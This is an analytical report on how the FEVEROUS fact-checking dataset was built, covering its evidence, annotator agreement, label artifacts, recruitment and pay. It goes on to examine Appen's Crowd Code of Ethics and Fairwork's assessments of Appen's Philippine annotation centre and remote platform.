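FEVER recorded no evidence for "not enough info" (NEI) claims. To train a model on them, Thorne and colleagues had to add either a random Wikipedia sentence or one from the page that best matched the claim. FEVEROUS instead required checkers to submit the most relevant evidence they had found, even when it was not enough to support or refute the claim.

Later experiments support that decision. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained the language model DeBERTa on scientific claims and varied only the evidence attached to the NEI examples. They tested it on 54 claims whose evidence was related but insufficient, as two annotators had confirmed. When trained with a fixed placeholder instead of evidence, the model recognised none of the 54 as NEI, although it scored perfectly on tests that used the same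 placeholder. It recognised 21.6% when trained on unrelated passages and 69.1% when trained on closely related but insufficient ones.

FEVEROUS has the harder kind of NEI example, but only 2,241 among its 71,291 training claims. The team made more by deleting a sentence or a table from complete evidence. This raised its model's F1 score on NEI claims, which reflects both missed and false detections, from 0.09 to 0.34 out of 1. Some of these artificial examples may be mislabelled, because checkers sometimes selected more evidence than a claim needed, so the evidence left after the deletion could still settle it.

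*Fact Extraction and VERification Over Unstructured and Structured information (FEVEROUS) Shared Task* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes how competing teams dealt with the shortage. The top two systems never predicted NEI, and one of them had relabelled the NEI training claims as supported. NEI claims made up 19% of the test set, so both systems got at least that share of the claims wrong and still finished ahead of everyone else. The winner got both the verdict and the evidence right for 27% of the claims.

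### Where the annotators disagreed

Checkers could report a claim that broke the rules instead of labelling it. They reported 2,534 claims, under 3% of those written. The most common reason was faulty grammar or spelling, followed by a lack of public information that could verify the claim. FEVER's checkers had flagged 6.63% of claims for vagueness or ambiguity alone. FEVEROUS's stricter rules may explain the difference, but so may the selection process its writers had passed. The guidelines also told checkers to use the question about being misled when a claim had several readings with different verdicts. FEVEROUS's checkers could therefore label some ambiguous claims that FEVER's checkers might have flagged.

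To measure agreement, the team had two or three people check some of the same claims, with 8,474 annotations in all. Kappa was 0.65 for both pairs and groups of three, slightly below FEVER's 0.68. But kappa depends on the mix of labels, which differs between the two datasets. If the sample had the same mix as the whole of FEVEROUS, annotators would agree by chance about 47% of the time, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean they gave the same verdict about 81% of the time. The same calculation for FEVER gives about 80%, so the lower kappa is not evidence that FEVEROUS's annotators disagreed more often.

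Pairs of annotators selected exactly the same evidence for 42% of the claims, and on these their kappa was 0.92. It fell steadily as their evidence diverged, to 0.11 when they shared none. The team concluded that most disagreement came from finding the evidence, and cited the 0.92 in defence of its question about misleading claims. But the 42% are probably easier than the rest, which makes the 0.92 weaker support, because two people are most likely to choose identical sentences and cells when a claim is simple and has one obvious source. A better test would give several annotators the same evidence for a random sample of claims. Annotators for TabFact, an earlier dataset of claims about tables, were given the evidence and reached a kappa of 0.75.

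In a third of the disagreements between pairs, one annotator had chosen NEI, although only 5% of the claims in the dataset have that label. If we again assume the same mix of labels, a second annotator would have confirmed fewer than half of the NEI verdicts. This matters more for the test set, where NEI claims are almost four times as common as in the dataset overall.

In the other two-thirds, one annotator chose supported and the other refuted. The team found four causes:

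- small counting errors in claims that required counting many cells
- a false detail that one annotator overlooked in a long claim
- relevant pages that were hard to find, for example because their titles did not appear in the claim
- accidental slips.

The first two are side effects of asking for claims that combine many facts, and competitors also noticed the second. Aly and colleagues report that many claims were true except for one wrong or missing detail, which is harder to spot in a 25-word sentence than in a nine-word one.

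Writers were poor at predicting what would make a claim hard to check. For each claim, the writer predicted the main difficulty, and the checker later recorded the actual one.

| Main difficulty | Writers' prediction | Checkers' report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in several pages or sections | 21,130 | 14,100 |
| Combining tables and text | 9,519 | 12,058 |
| Numerical reasoning | 9,664 | 8,827 |
| Several things with the same name | 1,046 | 1,754 |
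| Search terms missing from the claim | 552 | 1,148 |
| Other | 45,115 | 49,139 |

The totals understate the mismatch, because writers almost never identified the specific claims that had confusing names or lacked useful search terms. This is probably because they started with a page already open. The person who wrote about Evans, for example, never had to search for him. Writers could also overestimate a claim's difficulty. Someone who combined a table with a sentence might not know that another sentence on Wikipedia contained both facts.

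### Looking for words that give away the verdict

While the annotators worked, the team looked for artifacts using normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI), which measures how strongly two things go together:

nPMI(phrase, verdict) = log[p(phrase, verdict) / (p(phrase) × p(verdict))] / −log p(phrase, verdict)

The numerator compares how often the phrase and the verdict occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It equals the logarithm in the LMI formula that Schuster and colleagues used on FEVER. Dividing it as above gives each pair a score from −1 (never together) to 1 (only ever together), with 0 meaning unrelated.

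The strongest association reported in *FEVEROUS* is 0.23, between mutated claims and the refuted verdict. If mutated claims are a third of the dataset, about 57% of them were refuted, compared with 39% of all claims. Claims of the second type were associated with the supported verdict at 0.17, or about 72% supported compared with 56% overall, which fits the writers' preference for true claims when nobody told them otherwise. The words "which" and "who" were associated with the second type at 0.07. The team did not consider these patterns a concern, because the published data don't show which type each claim is. A model might still recognise a type by its style, but the association with "which" and "who" is weak.

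Evidence at the very start of a page was associated with supported verdicts (0.14), and evidence after the twentieth position was associated with NEI verdicts (0.09).

The team found no "strong" association between a claim's words and its verdict, but didn't define "strong". Even a phrase that strongly predicts the verdict can have a low nPMI. If a phrase appeared in 1% of FEVEROUS claims and all of those claims were refuted, its nPMI would be only 0.21. The figures Schuster and colleagues published for "did not", the most notorious phrase in FEVER, give an nPMI of about 0.2. A claim-only baseline is a better test because it can combine many weak clues.

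The team trained BERT on the claims alone, and it predicted 58% of the verdicts correctly. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%. On FEVER, a similar model had scored 61.7% against a baseline of 33.3%. The gain over the baseline was therefore 2 points on FEVEROUS and 28 on FEVER. The difference is still large after adjusting for the higher baseline on FEVEROUS, where BERT covered about 5% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, compared with 43% on FEVER.

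However, accuracy can miss artifacts when one label is so common. On a balanced set, any phrase that is more common in refuted claims than in supported ones improves a model's guesses. In FEVEROUS, a phrase has to be about 1.5 times as common in refuted claims as in supported ones before "refuted" becomes the better guess, and about 12 times as common in NEI claims before "NEI" does. Weaker clues could be present throughout the dataset without adding to the 58%.

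In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 4,000 FEVEROUS claims, split evenly between supported and refuted. The models scored 61% to 64% without evidence, where guessing would score 50%, and 76% to 82% with it. For comparison, a model trained on FEVER's claims without the evidence scored 79.09% in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* once the "not enough information" claims were removed.

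That 15-point difference doesn't reliably measure how much the new rules reduced artifacts. Bernardelle and colleagues did not train their models on FEVEROUS, so the models couldn't learn its writers' habits, and the researchers attribute the scores to facts the models had already learned. A better test would be to train a claim-only model on balanced FEVEROUS data. Without that test, the results are good evidence that FEVEROUS's wording reveals less about the correct label than FEVER's, but they don't establish that its artifacts are "minimal", as the team described them.

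A claim's wording is a stronger clue to where the evidence is. In *FEVEROUS*, a second model, given only the claim, predicted whether it needed sentences, table cells or both. It was right 62% of the time, against 43% for always choosing the most common answer.

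## FEVEROUS: hiring, testing and paying annotators through a contractor

Amazon sponsored the creation of *FEVEROUS*, and the University of Cambridge coordinated it. A contractor, which the paper doesn't name, supplied 57 claim writers and 54 checkers. Three project managers supervised them alongside the researchers.

### From language test to trial claims

Candidates for writing claims first took the contractor's tests of English grammar, spelling and fluency. They then tried a small version of the job by summarising a paragraph in one sentence and altering that sentence, either negating it or swapping one person, place or thing for another. Candidates for checking claims took the same tests and needed a higher score, although none of the tests involved searching for evidence.

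Candidates then went through calibration, which was two graded rounds of trial work with ten items each. For a writer, an item was a highlight (a table or four sentences from Wikipedia), and for a checker it was a finished claim. The researchers prepared the material, including model answers (claims, evidence and verdicts). The first round introduced the task, and candidates had to review their scores and feedback before starting the second, which included harder examples and special cases.

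Project managers graded writers' claims pass or fail on whether they followed the guidelines. They also judged whether the writer had predicted a suitable main difficulty for the checker. This feedback seems to have taught writers little, since they predicted difficulties badly later. Checkers' work was easier to grade objectively, because the managers could compare it with the researchers' answers. They scored the verdicts, the precision and recall of the evidence, the number of complete sets of evidence, and the difficulty the candidate reported. The paper doesn't report whether two managers would have given the same written claim the same grade.

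After both rounds, the managers approved 40% of the 141 candidate writers and 54% of the 100 candidate checkers. The language tests had already set a higher bar for checkers, so the lower rate for writers doesn't mean that writing was harder to learn. The approval rates also understate how selective the process was, since they appear to leave out anyone who failed the language tests.

### How well the trials predicted later work

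The team compared checkers' calibration scores, the share of trial verdicts they got right, with how often they agreed with other checkers on their first 100 real claims. Those who scored above 0.9 reached a kappa of around 0.8, while those below 0.6 reached about 0.5.

If the score covers all 20 trial claims, someone who scored above 0.9 made at most one mistake and someone who scored below 0.6 made at least nine. The managers evidently approved some people who got nearly half the verdicts wrong. They may have considered the evidence scores or improvement between the rounds, but the paper gives no pass mark.

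The early difference is probably based on few claims. Only about 10% of all checks were used to measure agreement, so each person's first 100 claims would include roughly ten that someone else had also checked. *FEVEROUS* doesn't report how many people were in each score group.

Over the whole project, the gap mostly closed. Checkers agreed with one another about equally often whatever their calibration score, except that those above 0.9 stayed ahead. The team attributes this to annotators continuing to align with each other. Weaker checkers may also have left or done fewer claims, which would narrow the gap without anyone improving. By the end, ten annotators had an average kappa below 0.60 and eight were above 0.70, so the group that started at 0.8 must have been small, or some of its members agreed less over time.

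If practice did close the gap, some of the 46 rejected checkers might have caught up too. Nobody can test this with the project's data, because rejected candidates never did any real work. The paper also has no comparable analysis for writers, although the managers kept "production reports" that included how many of each writer's claims checkers had reported as faulty.

The managers used these reports, together with the claims that several people had checked, to give annotators individual feedback. When disagreements showed that a guideline was unclear, the managers updated it or added an answer to the FAQ. Annotators could also open a page showing their own double-checked work beside their colleagues' answers, with the colleagues' ID numbers anonymised. This would help someone who had misread a rule, but it could also raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate if people moved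 towards the most common answer.

The FEVEROUS paper describes no group discussions like those in which FEVER's annotators settled hard cases, only corrections that managers passed to annotators.

### Writers from two countries

According to the main text, half of the claim writers were native speakers of US English and half were English speakers from the Philippines, but the supplement lists 33 and 24 respectively. The Philippine writers had to be "language-aware", meaning they had a degree in a language-related subject. The paper mentions no such requirement for the US writers. All 54 checkers were native speakers of US English and also had to be language-aware.

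The team relied on the contractor's screening to keep the English in the claims close to the US variety. The paper doesn't break down checkers' reports of faulty grammar and spelling by country, so readers can't use them to tell whether the screening worked equally well for both groups.

### The ethics statement

The ethics committee of Cambridge's Computer Lab approved the data collection. The paper doesn't describe what the committee examined, so the approval is not evidence that anyone at the university reviewed the annotators' pay.

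The researchers knew each annotator only by the identification number she used to log in, and stated that they had not collected personal data "in any way". The paper nevertheless publishes totals for the annotators' ages, genders and native languages, presumably supplied by the contractor. These show that 42 of the writers and 36 of the checkers were women. The age counts for checkers add up to 59 people, five more than the contractor employed in that role, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

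The dataset also includes a log of the checker's search terms for each claim, the links she clicked, the pages she reached and the time of each step in seconds. The team published the logs to help others build better search systems. The published fields don't include the checker's identification number, which makes it hard to piece together one person's work. The paper doesn't mention whether annotators knew their searches would become public.

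The team gave a weaker argument for the privacy of people named in the claims. It said the dataset contains no personally identifiable information or offensive content because writers could use only Wikipedia and general knowledge. But Wikipedia has articles about living people, and public information can still identify someone. The claim with the wrong vote count for Roberto Fico, for example, is a false statement about a living politician.

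On the annotators' well-being, the statement cites the contractor's code of ethics, whose six headings are Fair Pay, Inclusion, Crowd Voice, Privacy and Confidentiality, Communication, and Well-Being. The only heading explained is Crowd Voice, which means feedback mechanisms. The team doesn't report checking whether the contractor followed the code.

On pay, the paper has one sentence, stating that all annotators earned more than their local minimum wage. It leaves out:

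- the rates, and whether the contractor paid by the hour or by the claim
- the total cost of the annotation
- whether candidates received anything for the language tests and calibration
- whether a writer lost money when a checker reported her claim
- where in the US or the Philippines the annotators lived, and so which minimum wage applied
- whether they were employees or freelancers.

The US minimum wage law applies to employees, according to the Department of Labor. If the US annotators were freelancers, the law would not have guaranteed them the minimum, and they would have depended on the contractor to keep its promise.

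### What the minimum wage would mean per claim

Writers produced 93,758 claims, some of which didn't make it into the final dataset. They took 373 seconds on average to write three claims, and checkers took 165 seconds for each claim.

Writing: 93,758 ÷ 3 × 373 seconds ≈ 3,240 hours

Checking: 87,026 × 165 seconds ≈ 3,990 hours

The total is about 7,200 hours, plus perhaps a few hundred for repeated checks and claims that checkers reported. It excludes training and reading the guidelines. The average is 57 hours per writer and 74 per checker, so for most people this was probably a short or part-time job.

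The next step is to choose a minimum wage. The US federal minimum was $7.25 an hour, but workers are entitled to their state's rate if it is higher. The Congressional Research Service's *State Minimum Wages* (2020) lists 30 states and the District of Columbia with higher rates for 2021. Together they had about 61% of the country's labour force. Their median rate was $11, and the highest was $15, in the District of Columbia.

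The minimum wage for most work outside agriculture in Metro Manila rose to 537 pesos a day in November 2018, according to the news report *P25 minimum wage hike in NCR starts on Nov. 22*. That rate still applied when the annotators worked in 2021, since Recuenco (2022) reported that the next wage order was approved in May 2022. It equals about 67 pesos an hour for an eight-hour day.

The amounts below are illustrations of what these minimum wages would imply at the average speeds. They are not the annotators' reported pay.

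| Minimum wage, 2021 | Per hour | Per claim written | Per claim checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | $7.25 | $0.25 | $0.33 |
| Median of the higher US rates | $11.00 | $0.38 | $0.50 |
| District of Columbia | $15.00 | $0.52 | $0.69 |
| Metro Manila | 67 pesos | 2.3 pesos | (no Philippine checkers) |

At about 50 pesos to the dollar, 2.3 pesos is a little under five cents, less than a fifth of the lowest US figure. Some Philippine regions had much lower minimums than Manila, such as Ilocos, where the lowest was 282 pesos a day, or about 1.2 pesos per claim. A contractor could therefore pay every writer above the local minimum and still pay some several times as much as others for the same work. Differences in living costs justify part of such a gap, but the requester still gets an equally useful claim for much less money.

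Whether the promise was kept also depends on how the contractor calculated pay. Under a piece rate of $0.25 per claim, a writer who took three minutes instead of the average two would earn $5 an hour. To keep the promise to everyone, the contractor would have to base the piece rate on its slowest writers or top up their pay. Researchers could use the published logs to measure how widely checking times varied, but the logs have no identification numbers, so researchers can't tell whether particular people were consistently slow.

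Unpaid trials would lower earnings further. At the average speeds, the two calibration rounds would take a writer about two hours, assuming three claims per highlight, and a checker 55 minutes. Beginners working on difficult examples probably needed longer. A writer who then did 57 hours at exactly $7.25 would average about $7 an hour with the trials included. The 130 candidates whom the managers turned down would have spent roughly 215 hours on calibration between them, and if the contractor didn't pay for trials, they earned nothing.

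The same figures give a minimum for the missing total cost. If US and Philippine writers worked equal hours, paying everyone the federal or Manila minimum wage would have cost about $42,500 plus 91,500 pesos, or roughly $44,000 at 50 pesos to the dollar. That is about 50 cents per claim in the finished dataset. At $15 an hour for the US annotators, the total would be about $90,000. Amazon's actual bill would also have included the contractor's management costs and profit.

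Even a rate somewhat above the minimum wage could be low. The Congressional Research Service calculated that inflation had reduced the value of the US federal minimum by $1.45 between 2009 and 2020. In the Philippines, the labour secretary, Silvestre Bello III, doubted whether workers in Metro Manila could still cope with daily living costs on the minimum of 537 pesos (de Villa and Domingo, 2022). He spoke in 2022, after fuel prices had surged, but the rate had not changed since 2018.

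## Appen's Crowd Code of Ethics and an outside inspection

The FEVEROUS paper doesn't name its contractor, but it lists six headings that match those in the Crowd Code of Ethics of Appen, an Australian company that collects and labels data for AI developers. Appen (2019) announced the code on October 23, 2019. The code applies to the company's "crowd", more than a million independent contractors who work remotely. Appen also employs annotators on site. Fairwork (2025), a research project run from Oxford and Berlin, inspected Appen's centre in the Philippines and published the results in December 2025 as *AI Supply Chain Assessment: Appen*. The inspectors gathered detailed evidence on wages, targets and counselling, but the code doesn't cover the employees they studied.

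### What the six headings promise

In the table below, a commitment is something Appen promises to do or not do, an aim is something it hopes to achieve, and a description is something it says is already true.

| Heading | Appen's wording in 2019 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | Appen's "goal is to pay" contractors more than the minimum wage wherever it operates | Aim |
| Inclusion | Appen offers opportunities to people "of all abilities and backgrounds" | Description |
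| Crowd voice | The crowd "has a valued voice", and its feedback helps Appen improve | Description |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Appen requests information only for the project and releases no private data on individuals without consent | Commitment |
| Communication | "We believe in helpful, transparent, and responsive lines of communication" | Description (of a belief) |
| Well-being | Appen promotes wellness "through online forums and best practices" | Description |

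Only the privacy heading contains a promise that Appen could clearly break, for example by passing on a contributor's data without asking her. Fair pay is only a goal, so Appen could miss it everywhere without breaking the code. The wording on pay also leaves open whether unpaid tests and searches for tasks count as working time. Under the crowd voice heading, Appen doesn't commit to answering feedback or acting on it. The well-being heading doesn't cover working hours, breaks or disturbing material.

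Appen made its own Crowd Care team responsible for ensuring that the company followed the code. The announcement mentions no outside auditor and no remedy for underpaid contributors.

### Firmer for customers than for contributors

The current, undated text of Appen's *Crowd Code of Ethics* is on CrowdGen, the platform that replaced Appen Connect in August 2024. Five of the headings have barely changed. Under fair pay, "our goal is to pay" has become "strive to provide", which is still an aim. Appen now also says it ensures fair pay through "built-in technology capabilities" in its platform. "Ensure" implies a commitment, but the code doesn't define "fair". The page no longer mentions the Crowd Care team.

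Appen has told customers and critics that it pays above minimum wage, which its code states only as a goal. In *AI Ethics*, a post on the company's blog, Pardo (2022) wrote that "we pay above minimum wage" wherever a contributor lives. Appen (2025) repeated this in an April statement on content moderators' working conditions. Yet Appen's page for new contributors, *What you can expect from CrowdGen*, still has the wording "Our goal is to pay". The difference matters to research teams such as AVeriTeC's, which relied on Appen's guarantees of fair pay, because a goal is not evidence of what annotators earned.

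As evidence, Pardo cites a company survey from November 2021. It found that 16% of contributors had been living below the global poverty line, and that 77% of that group had risen above it since starting to work with Appen, which would be about 12% of all contributors. The post doesn't give the number of respondents or compare them with similar people who found other work, so the effect of Appen's pay is unclear. A person can also rise above that poverty line while earning less than the local minimum wage.

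Appen's privacy promise became weaker in its April 2025 statement. In the code, the company promises not to release a contributor's private data without consent. In the statement, it promises not to share the data "without lawful basis or consent". Data protection law often allows sharing on other grounds, such as a legal obligation, so the newer wording would allow sharing that the contributor never agreed to.

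### From an hourly wage to a price per task

Remote contributors usually earn a piece rate per judgment, meaning one answer to one task. According to Appen's *Guide to Fair Pay*, the company's annotation platform uses a machine-learning model to predict the time per judgment before a job starts. The platform then recommends a rate to the customer that works out to slightly more than the minimum wage in the countries the customer has chosen.

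When the price is only slightly above the minimum wage, a contributor who takes longer than the model predicts can still earn less than the minimum. Appen "encourages" customers to use the feature, and teams that don't have it must ask the company to switch it on. Appen may set rates differently on projects that its own staff manage.

An earlier version of Fairwork's criteria for remote platforms built in a margin for slower workers:

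fair piece rate = local minimum hourly wage / (average tasks per hour / 1.2)

A platform then had to show that at least 85% of its workers earned more than this minimum for each type of task. At the US federal minimum wage, the formula would raise the rate for FEVEROUS's claim writers from $0.25 to $0.30 per claim. Paying a "little over" the minimum wage could easily fall short of that 20% margin.

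Data labellers in Nairobi told reporters for 7 News' *Australia* (2025) that Appen had asked them for photos of children in return for a few cents. In its reply, Appen said its base rate in Kenya was $2.00 an hour, against a legal minimum of $0.73. The reporters noted that the company couldn't clarify how it guaranteed an hourly rate for work paid by the task. If Kenyan contributors do receive the base rate, they earn almost three times the minimum, but Appen published no earnings records that would confirm this.

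The same exchange exposed a gap in the code's privacy heading, which protects information about the crowd, when contributors are selling personal images. Appen told 7 News that it requires informed consent, but didn't explain what form the consent takes. It also said that it deletes all data after delivery because the copyright belongs to the client. Contributors have no obvious way to find out where their photos go after that.

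### Feedback and complaints

Contributors can raise a case on CrowdGen to ask a question, make a complaint or suggest clearer guidelines, and Appen aims to respond within two days. The company also told critics in April 2025 that it was introducing "NPS surveys" for individual projects, which usually ask how likely someone is to recommend a company, on a scale from 0 to 10. Appen can learn from these scores that contributors on a project are unhappy, but not which guideline confuses them. FEVER's annotators could identify confusing guidelines in their group discussions.

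Appen's *How do I avoid work rejection and non payment* tells contributors who dispute a payment to submit a ticket with evidence such as screenshots and emails. They can typically expect a response in three to five business days. If a dispute affects only some days' work, Appen pays for the other days first and withholds pay for the disputed days until it has resolved the dispute.

A contributor can also report illegal or unethical conduct anonymously through an outside service. Appen extends its whistleblower policy to crowd contractors, according to a modern slavery statement its chief executive signed in February 2026. The policy could help someone who suspects fraud or forced labour, but it is less clearly useful to someone who thinks a reviewer wrongly rejected her work.

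### Inside the Philippine centre

Appen agreed in June 2024 to let Fairwork assess its centre in Imus, a city in Cavite province, next to Metro Manila. The centre had about 1,400 data workers when the assessment began that September. The researchers started with public documents, visited the site in November, met managers and reviewed sample contracts and internal policies. They then surveyed workers in English and Filipino until early February 2025, received 129 valid responses, and interviewed 14 workers for about an hour each. They paid participants more than the local living wage, and Appen did not fund the research.

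The 129 respondents were volunteers and made up about 9% of the workforce. Workers with grievances may have been more likely to take part. Others may have stayed away because management helped circulate the invitation, even though Fairwork promised confidentiality and asked workers not to use their company email addresses. The percentages can therefore show that a problem was common among the respondents, but they aren't reliable estimates for everyone at Imus.

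Fairwork scores a company on five principles, each worth two points. A company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked sufficient evidence to award it, and doesn't prove that the company broke the rule. Appen scored 4 out of 10.

| Principle | Points | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | 1 | Pay above the legal minimum, but no proof of a living wage |
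| Fair conditions | 0 | High job strain, and no paid leave for most workers in their first year |
| Fair contracts | 0 | Insecure contracts and unpaid time off between projects |
| Fair management | 2 | Rules against harassment, routes for appeal and less monitoring |
| Fair representation | 1 | A new staff forum, but no recognised union or collective bargaining |

The score describes the centre after a year of discussions, during which Appen could change its practices and send more evidence. Appen earned the representation point for a forum that management agreed to set up during the site visit. It also ended screen monitoring, stopped collecting data on workers' trade union membership, and documented how workers could appeal. Without these changes, it might have earned only the point for pay.

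### Above the minimum, below a living wage

Workers at Imus earned a fixed ₱16,222.73 a month before tax, or about $278, including allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. Philippine law also requires a "13th-month" payment of at least a twelfth of the year's basic salary. Fairwork used the regional living wage for February 2025 from the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research organisation.

| | Pesos per day | Share of living wage |
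|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum for the region | 560 | 49% |
| Appen's basic pay | 644 | 56% |
| With allowances | 743 | 65% |
| With allowances and 13th-month pay (estimate) | 797 | 70% |
| IBON living wage | 1,146 | 100% |

Appen's basic pay was 15% above the legal minimum, which met the standard in its code, although the code doesn't cover these employees. IBON's estimate of a living wage was more than twice the minimum, so a company can keep a promise to pay more than the minimum wage and still pay far less than a worker needs.

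Appen's management disputed the comparison, arguing that the IBON figure should apply to a family, not to each worker. IBON does publish it as a "family living wage". Whether the pay meets it depends on how many people in a household earn. Two workers on ₱743 each would earn ₱1,486 a day, 30% more than the living wage, while a single earner would fall 35% short. IBON advised Fairwork to apply the figure to individuals because nobody could estimate the number of earners in each family. Fairwork followed this advice and withheld the point.

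IBON's practical reason doesn't show that every worker needs ₱1,146 a day, since a single worker without dependants may need much less. But Appen's approach can underestimate what a family needs, because it assumes a second income that some families don't have. Fairwork defines a living wage as enough for workers and their dependants, which favours the stricter test if the aim is to protect a parent who is the only earner.

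Only 5% of the workers surveyed said they never worried about covering their living costs, while 39% worried sometimes, 36% most of the time and 21% always. One parent said in an interview that they needed another job to pay the household bills. These answers can't establish the right living wage, but they make it hard to argue that the pay was enough for most respondents.

### Targets, breaks and unpaid leave

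One in five survey respondents struggled to meet their targets, and supervisors reprimanded them when they failed. Repeated failure could lead to a performance improvement programme, then to warnings and dismissal. Workers described headaches, blurry vision and back pain. Appen provided a nurse, a physiotherapist and workstation adjustments.

Some projects measured "tool time", the hours a worker spent actively submitting tasks. After two minutes without activity, the software began counting idle time. Managers told Fairwork that workers got two paid 15-minute breaks a day, but on certain projects only if they logged eight hours of tool time. Since the standard working day was also eight hours, anyone who took the breaks would miss the target. Marites, Fairwork's name for a worker who tagged items in thousands of images a day, said colleagues clicked each other's mice so they could go to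 the toilet.

This kind of target can also damage the data, because annotators can appear idle when they stop to think about a difficult label, and a colleague's click registers as work. Fairwork didn't measure label accuracy, so the effect at Imus is unknown.

Philippine law gives these workers five days of paid leave only after they have worked for a year. Newer workers had no paid leave, and some made up sick days by working on their days off. A longer-serving worker, "Carlos", also had to make up time after an illness and a family emergency.

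The contracts lasted as long as a project but gave no end date, and when a client withdrew or sent less work, Appen could put people on "mandatory time off" without pay. Management said this usually lasted no more than a week and that it tried to find them other projects, but Marites said she had sometimes waited months. A worker paid ₱743 a day would lose about 23% of a month's pay in one five-day week without work, and after two such weeks would earn less that month than someone paid the legal minimum all month. Appen still got its point for pay, because Fairwork's minimum-wage test covers only hours worked.

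Nearly half of the survey respondents had been at Appen for three years or more, yet the company didn't offer them permanent contracts. Managers described permanent contracts and paid leave for newer staff as near-term goals.

Some of the interviews suggest that Appen's two points for management were generous. The first point requires a company to ensure that workers don't suffer for raising concerns. Carlos had seen people lose their jobs after complaining, and said that a colleague had received a warning for resting his eyes. Other interviewees called their managers supportive, and workers generally considered the anti-harassment policies effective. Experiences may have differed between projects, and a single score for the whole centre can't reflect that.

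### Help for content moderators

Some workers at Imus moderated explicit or violent content. One said the images had come to seem normal but returned in dreams and everyday conversation. Another remembered them when off duty but said the company provided support and people got used to the work.

In November 2024, Appen launched a wellness programme for moderators. It gave them ten extra days of paid leave a year, called "reset days", and required them to attend a mental health seminar. They could ask for flexible schedules or a temporary move to other work. Team leaders and human resources staff learned to recognise signs of distress. In 2025, Appen added psychological assessments before people started moderating and three online check-ins a year. An outside agency provided counselling at any hour.

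New moderators also tried 20 sample tasks so that they knew what they were agreeing to, and recruiters had a standard procedure for explaining the risks. Workers could ask to change projects, but many told Fairwork they had little real choice about which assignments to accept. Someone who turned down moderation risked having no other project and therefore no pay.

Software could blur disturbing images, but managers said workers had "no choice but to unblur the image" when the blurring prevented an accurate decision. Counselling continued for only two weeks after a worker left, whereas UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, recommends at least 24 months. The longer period would help people whose symptoms appear or persist after they lose their income from the job.

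Appen promises to warn remote contributors in the project description if they might see harmful content, and to let them skip it, report it and get support. Contributors who are paid per task may still lose money by skipping one. On its pages for contributors, Appen doesn't mention the paid reset days that employees receive.

In its April 2025 statement about content moderators, Appen wrote that it "does not engage in this type of content moderation work", although its programme for moderators at Imus had already been running for five months. "This type" may refer to a narrower kind of moderation. Later in the statement, Appen described counselling, extra paid leave and project rotation for "rare cases involving sensitive content", much like the measures at Imus.

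Fairwork lists 15 changes that Appen made during the assessment, counting the parts of the wellness programme separately. Nine concerned content moderation. Five concerned management:

- information for new employees about conduct, harassment and their rights
- a route for appealing against dismissal
- a route for appealing against quality audits and performance scores
- the end of data collection on trade union membership
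- the end of monitoring with Time Doctor, a tool that could record workers' screens.

The remaining change was the staff forum, which meets monthly in paid time and elects its leaders each year. None of the 15 changes raised basic pay, ended mandatory time off or reduced the targets for ordinary annotators. The inspection's benefits went mostly to moderators and to people who needed to make a complaint.

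### Appen's remote platform

The people covered by the code fall under a separate Fairwork rating for "cloudwork", which is paid online work that people can do from anywhere. The *Cloudwork Ratings 2025*, published in May 2025 and still the latest as of late August 2026, gave Appen 3 out of 10 and ranked it eighth of 16 platforms (Fairwork, 2025). Prolific scored 5, and Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 0.

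| Principle | Employees at Imus | Remote contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | 1 | 0 |
| Fair conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Fair contracts | 0 | 0 |
| Fair management | 2 | 0 |
| Fair representation | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** |

Fairwork used different criteria for the two ratings, so the scores don't show that remote contributors had better conditions than employees. Appen earned its points for remote work for measures to make more jobs available and for health and safety policies. At Imus, the researchers also had evidence from inside the centre that targets caused strain.

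Appen gave Fairwork evidence of a minimum-wage policy for remote work, but received no point for it because it had not met the basic requirement of paying on time for all completed work. Fairwork's *Appen (Cloudwork)* records that Appen received both pay points in an earlier round, apparently in 2021. Those points were based on systems to promote timely payment and a policy to promote pay above the minimum wage, not on published earnings.

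"Alejandra", a contributor in Peru, told Fairwork that she spent six to nine hours a day on the remote work, including unpaid training and qualification tests, and aimed to earn $10 to $15. That target was close to a basic salary in Peru, which Fairwork put at a little over $300 a month, or about $14 per working day. Some days she made only $1 or $3, because tasks appeared late or other people took them first.

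Alejandra had few complaints about payment or support until the move to CrowdGen. Then her pay arrived two weeks late, and she got automated replies to her questions. In September 2024, the day after she earned $30, she lost access to a client's platform. Appen sent her a list of possible reasons, including poor work and working from another country, but she believed none of them applied to her. She waited two months for an answer to her ticket, and then learned only that the company was investigating. Four months later, she still had no explanation.

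Her account is only one case, and Fairwork invited platforms to comment but published no comment from Appen. Her case is still a more direct test of what Appen says about communication than anything at Imus could be. Appen believes in "responsive" communication and now aims to reply in two days. An automated message might meet that target without helping a contributor recover her account.

During this round, Appen was changing its remote work by replacing tests for individual projects with broader qualifications, to reduce the number of unpaid assessments. It was also introducing paid training for qualified contributors who struggled to find work. These changes address unpaid time, which the price per task does not include.

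In its February 2026 statement, Appen again cited the code as its way of protecting crowd workers' welfare and judged the risk of modern slavery in its operations and supply chain to be relatively low. It acknowledged that "more work remains" and planned to screen and audit its suppliers, but it announced no outside audit of whether it follows the code itself.

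## AVeriTeC: editing real claims instead of inventing them

FEVER and FEVEROUS gave their writers rules that made claims easy to understand and check, but politicians and people on social media don't follow such rules. *AVeriTeC*, whose three creators had all worked on FEVEROUS, therefore took its 4,568 claims from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations, including Africa Check and PolitiFact. Each claim had seemed important enough for a journalist to investigate. In a random sample of 20, 11 came from social media posts and four from politicians' speeches. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) adds that invented claims differ from what people actually assert, so a model's score on them may not carry over to real misinformation.

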